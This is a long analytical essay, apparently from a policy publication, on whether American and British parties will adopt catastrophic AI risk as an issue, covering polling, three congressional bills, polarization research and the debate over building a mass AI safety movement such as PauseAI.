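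This partial agreement among contenders is the third sign. They endorsed regulation in a week when everybody was talking about Coxon, and they gave up little by doing so. Competition in the primary could either strengthen the commitment or leave it where it is. Suppose 3% of primary voters (an invented figure) would choose a candidate based on AI risk. If only one of eight candidates appeals to them, that candidate could gain up to 3 points, but if all eight say the same thing, each gains less than half a point on average and has more reason to talk about something else. A candidate who still wants those voters has to promise more than the others, which would be good news for supporters of strict rules, or attack a rival for taking the industry's money.

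Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, came to AI risk through economics. In December 2025 he called for a national pause on building data centers, two months before he met with Yudkowsky and Soares. Transformer attributes his early interest to his long fight against unaccountable billionaires, which overlaps with the aims of superintelligence's opponents. Sanders is 85, so a younger candidate will probably have to be the one to combine economic populism and AI risk in a presidential race. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the likely contender closest to his politics. One obstacle is that this wing of the party dislikes the people who built the AI safety field. A former Biden official told Politico that "on the left they think EAs are the devil," meaning effective altruists.

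### Grievance and catastrophe

A party can campaign on AI's economic harms without taking up catastrophic risk as an issue. A party that has taken it up will want rules for the models themselves, such as testing before release, and not only relief from the economic harms.

By this measure the Democrats have mostly adopted the grievance. The contenders' technology messages were most often about data centers and banning phones in schools, according to Mills and Curi. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the party's House campaign committee referred to AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. The messages mainly attacked Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. One exception was a Democratic-side advertisement in Montana in which Paul Christiano, a well-known safety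 researcher, warned that AI might cause human extinction.

Public grievance against AI companies could still lead to action on catastrophic risk. A president who won by attacking the companies would owe them little, and might find a licensing law a convenient way to keep a campaign promise to act against them. But a tax on data centers would keep that promise just as well, and more voters would notice it.

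### The Republicans

Trump has clearly taken the opposite side. On September 21 he mocked the warnings of disaster, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). A week later he signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. After the midterms he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The Republicans' 2024 platform had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

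The administration's actions are more cautious than its slogans. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift among prominent officials after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration does now. So a government can act on catastrophic risk while its leader ridicules the idea. That may suit insiders, but it gives voters no reason to associate the party with the cause.

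Vice President JD Vance, a likely candidate in 2028, distrusts AI companies but doesn't want to regulate them. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when AI executives asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse," and that he worries heavy rules would protect the biggest firms from smaller competitors. This is a populist argument against the bills that other populists support. It can persuade voters who hate the AI companies, which is a weakness in any plan to use anger at billionaires to build support for action on catastrophic risk.

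Other Republicans take the opposite side. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, another possible contender, has been among the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation. Steve Bannon, who signed the petition against superintelligence, holds no office but has a large audience among Trump's supporters. In De Vries and Hobolt's terms, any of these Republicans could use AI to divide the party in the next primary.

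Such a challenger could appeal to Republican voters, though more on data centers than on AI itself. Republicans oppose a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll. But Navigator Research found in October that 54% of them viewed AI favorably and 39% unfavorably, after an even split in September. The September split may have been a brief reaction to the warnings, since Republicans were about as favorable in December 2025 as in October. A challenger would therefore do better campaigning on data centers or children's safety than on extinction. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas offers the party a milder course, with safeguards that still let the US move fast.

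### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The details below come from Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
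| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

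The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing catastrophic risk. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release, and the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before the presidential election.

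The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original in July 2026, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not put his name to it, though he and Trahan are still talking. Republican support may have depended on overriding state laws.

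None of this counts as adoption yet by the fourth sign. Four of the five lead sponsors are Democrats, but legislators choose for themselves which bills to sponsor, and none of the five is among the eight possible presidential candidates whom Stokel-Walker profiles. Party leaders show their priorities by what they bring to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

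### What holds both parties back

Leading the Future and Public First, which are on opposite sides of AI regulation, both fund Democrats and Republicans. A party that chose one side would therefore lose some donations and invite attacks funded by the other. A candidate can raise money from people who want regulation, but anyone who hopes to win a general election has a reason to stay vague until the other side's money has gone elsewhere.

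Politicians also want the growth that AI might bring, and a governor like Newsom has to regulate companies that his state's economy depends on. Voters like some of what AI offers. About two thirds of Americans told Navigator Research that they found its promise in medicine appealing, and 56% use AI every week.

Both parties can use China to sound tough on AI without slowing it down. Vance argues that restrictions at home would give China the advantage. In early December members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over chips that reached China. A politician can support both strict export controls and a strict licensing law, but one who supports only export controls can still claim to be taking AI seriously.

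The biggest obstacle is probably that voters care more about other issues. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. Hashim and colleagues reply that guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet their single-issue voters can swing elections. They have a fair point that a voting bloc need not be large, but those causes have had decades to build organizations that tell supporters whom to vote for, and AI safety groups have barely started. In *Special Edition*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, nevertheless calls AI the number-one issue of 2028 (Lehane, 2026). He concedes that nobody knows what form the issue will take, and his company would like to help shape the candidates' positions on it.

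### Britain, where small parties can gain more

Challenger parties have a better opening in Britain. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* found in a December 2025 survey that only about 44% of 2024 Labour voters would vote Labour again. Those leaving were markedly more worried about AI than those staying. Among those leaving, voters who had lost faith in the state tended to go to Reform UK, on the populist right, and those who still trusted it to the Greens.

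The survey doesn't show that AI made anyone leave Labour. Women, for example, were more worried about AI and quicker to abandon the party, but they may have left for other reasons. The cost of living, the health service and the economy topped the list of national issues in a June 2026 survey by the ONS, the UK's statistics office. Still, a small party can benefit from a neglected issue without winning over most voters. In a seat won by less than 3% of the vote, the result changes if 1.5% of voters move from the winner to the runner-up. Small parties can also change policy without winning seats. In 2013, David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the EU before the anti-EU party UKIP had won a seat in the House of Commons. The reward is more direct under the proportional system that gave Germany's Greens their seats, since a small party may join a governing coalition.

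UK Compass found one message that appealed to both Reform and Green voters, which presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of billionaires. Its appeal again rests on grievance. In a YouGov survey that same month, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, so a party would have public agreement to draw on. But City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* describes the divide at Westminster as one between faster adoption and worries about jobs, misinformation and privacy.

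Labour's record shows that a manifesto promise to regulate AI doesn't guarantee legislation. In 2024 the party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a huge majority, but at the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians were still asking for binding rules.

### Signs to watch before the 2028 election

The same five signs can show whether an American party adopts catastrophic risk, and roughly when the evidence will arrive.

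| When | Would point to adoption | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, in Congress | Party leaders schedule a vote on a testing or licensing bill and press members to support it | Leaders pass bills on data centers and children, and leave frontier AI in committee |
| 2027 to mid-2028, in the primaries | Contenders pay for advertisements about losing control of AI and attack rivals as weak on it | They mention it only after an incident |
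| Throughout, in polls | One party leads clearly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the share who trust neither falls toward the 26% for the economy | The share who trust neither stays above 40% |
| Summer 2028, in the platform | The text names the danger and a legal power to stop a dangerous model | The text covers only jobs, energy, children and China |
| Fall 2028, in the campaign | The nominee raises it unprompted in the convention speech and debates | The nominee drops it after the primaries |

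Votes in Congress may overstate members' support for AI regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. Members can safely vote for a bill they know will never take effect. A compromise that Trump signed would be better evidence of what Congress was willing to do, but it would also make it harder for either party to claim the issue as its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI, so a Republican nominee may match the Democrats instead of opposing them. Campaigners might then get their law without either party making AI risk its issue.

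The Democrats will probably run on AI in 2028 but probably won't make catastrophic risk the center of that campaign. A serious accident or a nominee who believes the warnings could change this quickly. The first evidence of the party's priorities may come from congressional hearings early in 2027. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said before the midterms that his party would bring AI executives before Congress if it won the House. Each member gets only a few minutes at a hearing, so whether they ask about electricity prices or about the companies' unreleased models would suggest which issue the party plans to emphasize.

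## Whether mass politics would divide AI safety by party

A party that campaigns on AI risk can win votes in Congress for AI safety, but it may also give the other party's voters a reason to oppose the cause. Some people in AI safety therefore want to keep the subject out of mass politics. They don't want it to become partisan like climate change, which most Democrats but few Republicans in the US now regard as a major threat.

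### What counts as polarization

Polarization here means the process of views on an issue dividing along party lines. The simplest measure is the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view. People can disagree bitterly without any gap, as they would if half of each party wanted to pause AI and half didn't. An issue can also be highly salient without dividing the parties, as terrorism was in the US in the weeks after September 11, 2001.

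Sorting is the narrower case in which people adjust their views to fit their party or, less often, change parties to fit their views. Suppose 30 out of 50 Democrats and 30 out of 50 Republicans support a licensing rule for AI. If ten more Democrats start supporting the rule and ten Republicans stop, total support is still 60 out of 100, but the gap between the parties grows from zero to 40 percentage points. A poll that reported only the total would not show the change. A gap can also open without sorting, for example when new evidence persuades one party's voters and never reaches the other's.

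### How leaders divide their voters

Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, explains how disagreements among leaders spread to voters. Together with later work on party identity, it gives a sequence of four steps:

1. Party leaders take opposed positions in public. As long as they agree, people who follow the news mostly hear one message and tend to accept it.
2. Attentive partisans learn the cue. They hear both messages, but accept their own side's and resist the other's because they recognize where it comes from. People who ignore politics barely change.
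3. The view becomes part of a group's identity. A person's position now tells friends which side that person is on, and the wrong one can be embarrassing.
4. Compromise becomes costly. A legislator who works with the other party looks disloyal and may lose a primary.

Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. When leaders mostly backed it, the most attentive Americans were its strongest supporters. After leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war, while attentive conservatives largely kept supporting it.

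*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, one on offshore drilling and one on an immigration bill. Participants who learned that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when the other side had the better argument. They also felt more confident in their opinions.

None of the four steps requires a mass movement, or even much salience.

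### Climate change in the United States

In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the shares were about three quarters of Democrats and two fifths of Republicans, and by 2021 they were 82% and 29%. In 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans told Pew that climate change was a major threat to the country.

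Republican leaders were once close to Democrats on climate change. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect, and John McCain ran for president in 2008 with a plan to cap emissions. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary badly, though he had angered conservatives on other issues too. In 2022 the largest climate law in US history passed with no Republican votes.

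The partisan gap on climate change grew partly because Democrats became more concerned. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who saw climate change as a major threat rose by 20 points in the decade to 2022, while the Republican share hardly changed. So a cause can gain supporters even as it becomes more polarized.

### Who divided the parties on climate

Researchers disagree about whether politicians, industry or activists did most to divide voters over climate change. Part of the evidence that politicians did comes from the fall of 1997, when President Clinton's administration campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's view while strong Republicans had not. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied decades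 of news coverage and found that politicians appeared far more often than organized climate skeptics, and that Democrats spoke up earlier and more often than Republicans. In their account, many Republican voters were reacting against Democrats such as Al Gore before Republican leaders had said much.

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), blame a small group of scientists and the industries and think tanks that helped them cast doubt on the evidence. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap similarly traced the work of conservative think tanks against the Kyoto treaty. These accounts are compatible with Merkley and Stecula's, because a company can influence voters without appearing in the news itself, by persuading or funding the politicians those voters listen to.

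Activists are the least likely to have started the division over climate. The parties were already more than 30 points apart on it by 2008, and the large American climate marches didn't begin until 2014. Activists may still have widened the gap. In December 2018 researchers described the Green New Deal, a plan for climate spending and jobs, to registered voters. Most had never heard of it, and 64% of Republicans supported it. By April 2019 Republican support had fallen to 44%. Young activists had promoted the plan in the meantime, but so had Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Fox News had attacked it constantly, so the drop doesn't show what effect the activists alone would have had.

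### Where AI stands

Partisan gaps on AI are much smaller, and a few years ago Republicans were more worried than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys in which Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell after 2023. Later figures come from *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) and from an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The table also includes a poll from *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier) and the exit poll figures that Lundry gives by party.

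| View | When | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 2025 | 60% | 53% | Cobb County Courier |
| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | June 2026 | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute |
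| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Oppose a data center in their community | November 2026 | 87% | 62% | Lundry |

The parties are closest on safeguards, such as an off switch, which few people in any party would reject, and furthest apart on the pace of AI and on data centers. The AI Policy Institute calls the partisan differences in its survey negligible, which somewhat understates them. When asked about a local data center with no AI rules, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose a ban. That 14-point gap is larger than the one the institute reports as its widest, which was 11 points on export controls, with Republicans more in favor. The smaller gaps may not be real differences, because with about 340 Republicans in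 the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 points.

Some of the change since 2023 probably reflects who is president. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that polled Americans daily, found that Republican support for AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. It suggests that people may see more to gain from a technology when their own party is about to govern, but also that AI could become as divided by party as climate science. If support does depend on which party governs, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, which has never happened with the gap on climate.

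Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies have diverged faster. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties viewed the companies about equally favorably in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them and Republicans viewed them more favorably than before. A campaign that blames AI risk on greedy companies may therefore divide the parties more than one that presents it as a loss of human control.

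Competition with China is also likely to divide the parties. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead. AP-NORC also found that Republicans put more weight on competing with other countries, although most people in both parties thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. So the parties mostly agree that there is a danger, and disagree more about what the country should give up to reduce it.

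### Data centers and the Democratic tilt

Republican and Democratic areas voted much the same way on data centers in November. In Morgan County, Illinois, which usually votes Republican, 88% of voters chose restriction, and in Alhambra, a mostly Democratic city near Los Angeles, 83% voted to keep the city's ban. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily said at the Newsweek webinar that he saw little difference between the parties in these votes.

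This is compatible with the 25-point gap between individual voters. If voters matched the exit poll, about 70% of them would oppose a data center in a town with 70 Republicans for every 30 Democrats (0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 87 = 69.5). About 80% would oppose it in a town with the proportions reversed. That 10-point difference is easy to miss among measures on different questions in different places.

CBS News also found that most data center opponents voted for Democrats, and concluded that the opposition benefited the party. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by four survey researchers, suggests the same. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters.

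A Democratic tilt among data center opponents doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. In a hypothetical electorate of 40 Democrats, 40 Republicans and 20 independents, where all the partisans vote for their own party and the independents split evenly, the election would be tied. At the exit poll's rates of opposition (78% for independents), about 57% of data center opponents would still have voted Democratic, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centers. The tilt still matters because politicians in both parties can read the polls. If Republican leaders decide that data center opponents are Democrats, those leaders have less reason to court the opponents.

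### Experiments on AI opinion

Researchers could test polarization directly by telling randomly chosen voters that one party's leaders support an AI safety rule and the other's oppose it. Most experiments on AI have tested something slightly different. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

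The statements brought participants' opinions of AI closer together, because those who began with a good opinion responded more to the pessimistic statement and those who began with a bad one responded more to the optimistic statement. But the politicians making the statements were fictitious, so participants had to judge the arguments without party loyalty to guide them. The study is therefore good evidence about the period before step 1 but weak evidence about what follows it. The researchers also ran it in late 2024, when party leaders had said little about AI.

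Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitated to take up the issue.

A less reassuring survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues, found that beliefs about whether AI replaces workers or helps them already differed by party. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports their view that politicians could easily exploit this division. The survey can't show whether leaders created the division, and it covered jobs rather than catastrophe. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, came closer to the right design by randomly varying both the message and its source. However, their messages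 were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models.

Polls taken soon after party leaders take a position are a rough substitute for a party-cue experiment. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most Republicans favored all five regulatory proposals in a survey taken soon after the White House published a plan opposing AI regulation. The AP-NORC poll began three days after Trump mocked warnings of disaster, and about half of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast. Many may not have heard him, or may hold their view too strongly to be swayed. Zaller's account predicts slower change among people who pay little attention to politics, so these polls don't rule out a wider gap between the parties later.

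### The argument for staying out of mass politics

People who want to avoid a mass movement because of polarization argue that it would need allies, and that many of the experienced ones, such as unions and climate groups, are on the left. They expect Democratic politicians to take up the cause and attach it to the rest of their program. Republican leaders would then oppose it, their voters would follow, and a law that needed both parties would fail.

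In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht expects that once AI becomes a major political issue, politicians will use it to talk about whatever they already cared about, and policy will depend on the public mood about the economy or big companies. His example is Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks they ended up with a bad proposal, and that its success will depend more on what voters think of democratic socialism than on anything about AI.

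But Leicht also thinks their wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway. If so, safety campaigners who talked to them can't have done much to divide the parties. His better point is that advocates might delay the division long enough to settle some technical rules first. A few years could matter a great deal if AI keeps advancing quickly.

### Issues that divided without a movement

In June 2020, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Pew that they regularly wore a mask in stores. No mass movement for masks had formed in the three months since the pandemic reached the country. President Trump's reluctance to wear one and Democratic governors' mandates were enough to divide the parties.

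AI has also been moving toward partisan division in state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and surveyed 129 state legislators. They describe four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue becomes attached to. For instance, a bill on AI in hiring can come to be treated as a civil rights bill, and the parties already have positions on civil rights. Cooperation was common between 2019 and 2022, partly because legislators deferred to academics and could attach AI to a less controversial field. It became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and bills became stricter. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, so these findings rest mostly on the case studies.

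None of these triggers requires a mass movement, so the parties could divide over AI safety even if AI safety groups stay small, especially now that Trump has made faster AI development part of his program. A mass movement could speed up the division, but avoiding one would not necessarily prevent it.

### Mass causes that kept both parties

Some mass campaigns have avoided siding with a party. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, built chapters across the US, and in 1984 President Reagan signed into law the higher drinking age it wanted. Pensioners are a mass constituency in both parties, and leaders of both promise to protect Social Security.

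Britain is the more useful comparison because the issue was climate change. Friends of the Earth organized a mass campaign for a law with binding emissions targets, and David Cameron's Conservatives competed with Labour to look greener. Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. The consensus lasted well over a decade and broke when Conservative leaders turned against the targets. So the same issue, also backed by a mass campaign, took a very different course when leaders on the right saw an advantage in supporting it.

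These cases show that a movement can keep the support of both parties, but not how often this happens. No party wanted to defend drunk drivers, whereas the American president already defends rapid AI development. The easiest time to make AI safety a cause that nobody opposes may therefore have passed.

### What a polarized issue can win

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, passed without any Republican votes. A polarized cause can therefore win when its party governs, but that may take a long time. Since 1981, Democrats have held the White House and both chambers in only three of 23 Congresses. Suppose a low-profile bill with support in both parties has a 5% chance of passing in any Congress (an invented figure). A party-line bill that can pass only under full Democratic control would need about a 38% chance in each Congress with such control to do as well in the long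 run.

The Senate makes it harder for one party to pass AI safety laws alone, because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats avoided the filibuster for their 2022 climate law by using a budget procedure, but a licensing rule for AI models probably wouldn't qualify, because it isn't mainly about taxes or spending.

Democrats cannot control both the White House and Congress before January 2029. People who expect the crucial decisions about AI before then have a strong reason to want Republican support. Polarization is less of a concern for those who expect the decisions in the 2030s, or who mainly want laws in states that Democrats already run. Even a bipartisan bill needs someone interested enough to bring it to a vote, and a mass constituency is supposed to help create that interest.

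### Trying to keep both parties

Many campaigners share the fear of polarization but still want a movement. Felix De Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarized and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs." His group welcomes people who support its proposals, whatever their worries about AI, and tries to use messages that suit both parties. A pause advocate commenting on another Transformer article argued that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration. The commenter thinks mass unemployment and extinction can both alarm the populist right if campaigners use its language and don't present AI as another left-wing cause.

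Republicans are divided enough to make bipartisan support for AI safety plausible. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Republican leaders twice failed to get a block on state AI laws into must-pass bills. Framing may also help. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. When the question described a formal review before release, the figures were 66% and 64%. The security wording put off Democrats, so campaigners who choose it to please Republicans may lose some support on the left.

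A nonpartisan group can't control who repeats its message. An endorsement from Sanders reaches far more people than a PauseAI leaflet, and if Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, it may push Republicans away even if no Republican leader responds. Campaigners can reduce that risk by seeking joint endorsements from a Republican and a Democrat, like the backing Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave their AI bill, so that voters in each party hear the case from someone on their own side.

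## The arguments for and against building a mass movement

The fear of dividing the parties is only one reason people in AI safety disagree about building a mass movement. Da Rui and Fournes make the fullest case for one in their essay on PauseAI. In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a movement would probably do more harm than good. Both sides want governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about what makes politicians act and whether organizers could control a movement once it grew.

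### PauseAI's case

PauseAI's argument has four premises:

1. Politicians who accept that catastrophic AI risk is real still don't act on it.
2. They hold back because acting would cost them politically and gain them nothing.
3. An organized public would give them a reason to act.
4. The organization has to exist before a crisis, because the chance to change policy will be brief.

There is little evidence that persuaded politicians do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes rely on an imagined member of the European Parliament and on Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. In Britain, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation, according to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). The briefings won signatures but not yet the law the campaign wants. Convinced politicians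 may sign on to a cause without putting much effort into it.

Da Rui and Fournes attribute this reluctance partly to reputation. In quantitative finance, where Fournes used to work, a fund manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. A politician who warns about superintelligence before colleagues do takes a similar risk. If this is right, a movement with too few votes to threaten anyone could still help by making the worry respectable. But insiders can do that too. American politicians began calling for legislation within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation, too soon for a movement to have organized them. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments reached earlier international moratoria, such as one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They think AI needs such a constituency because companies and governments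 have much stronger reasons to keep developing it.

Research gives more support to the premise that an organized public can influence politicians. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, large and united demonstrations changed what Belgian politicians said they intended to do. There is also good evidence on how movements find committed members. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were ties to other participants and earlier experience of organizing, both of which were more common among those who went. PauseAI therefore asks volunteers to recruit people they know and train them to recruit others.

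None of this shows that PauseAI can organize enough people. One of its more concrete results was insider influence that didn't depend on voters. Eight members of the European Parliament attended its Brussels conference, and the conference led Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability.

The kind of crisis that PauseAI had said it was preparing for came in September 2026. Its UK chapter, which already existed, gained many sign-ups and two months later held a march more than three times as large as February's. A group founded that September would probably have struggled to do the same. But there is no sign yet that the extra marchers changed a law.

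Even a successful movement couldn't bring about a pause alone. Da Rui and Fournes list five requirements: a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a workable treaty design, and the capacity to use a crisis. They expect PauseAI to help with the mandate, the political will and using a crisis. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 20% chance that the expert agreement and the treaty design will both be ready in time. Then no movement could raise the chance of a pause above 20%. Da Rui and Fournes add that a constituency would help any serious safety policy, not just a pause.

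### Demands that go out of date

Leicht thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a movement because the useful policies keep changing with technical details, such as how much computing power goes into training a model and how much into running it. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a movement commit to specific demands and may feel betrayed when leaders change them. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would now be unworkable.

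PauseAI responds with one simple demand that contains no such number. There is some evidence that this works. In March 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Developers passed that level long ago, yet people still march for a pause.

The details will matter once governments start negotiating, because a treaty has to define which systems it covers. PauseAI's members would then have to decide whether a compromise was good enough, as nuclear freeze supporters did when the House amended their resolution. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better policy than a pause if one emerged, but members who joined to demand a pause might not follow.

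Leicht's main example is Brexit. The campaign to leave the European Union united people with different motives around one demand, and UKIP, the party most identified with it, did badly after the referendum. But many of the same voters later supported Reform UK, led by UKIP's former leader Nigel Farage, with immigration as the main issue. So a movement can sometimes survive by changing its demand, though usually to one its supporters already like.

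### Success that members can't see

Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see from the number of deaths whether a policy was working. Leicht points out that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could increase it. If protests persuade a company not to release a model, the company may keep using it internally, where outsiders know less about it. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht says the most frightening scenarios involve models that companies use only internally.

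Da Rui and Fournes list five ways in which their movement could fail, but they don't include the lack of a measure of AI risk. They could answer that members can count laws and treaties, and that the nuclear freeze campaign had no measure of the risk of war either. But an AI movement could fade after a weak treaty, much as the freeze lost supporters once governments seemed to be dealing with the danger.

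### Capture by other causes

Capture is the takeover of a movement or a law by people with other aims. Leicht expects it because a mass movement would need people who dislike AI for reasons such as jobs, the environment or distrust of technology companies. Their complaints are easier to campaign on than loss of control, so these people would gradually set the movement's direction. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that did little to prevent a catastrophe. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*, many of these potential recruits believe billionaires are forcing AI on them to cut jobs and expand surveillance.

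A movement could also end up helping AI companies. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post passed on a worry that the companies would turn public pressure into rules that protect them. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, created by the US in 1887 to regulate railroads, which critics say the railroads came to control. Another commenter replied that this could happen to any regulator, whether or not a movement had demanded it.

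PauseAI's main safeguard is its structure. National chapters run their own work, but each adopts a charter, a set of public positions and a code of conduct. They use the PauseAI name under a license that the global organization can revoke, and they refer important press requests to its communications director. This safeguard is mostly a plan. In mid-2026 PauseAI was still setting up its control over the chapters' websites and social media accounts, and Da Rui and Fournes give no example of PauseAI revoking a license.

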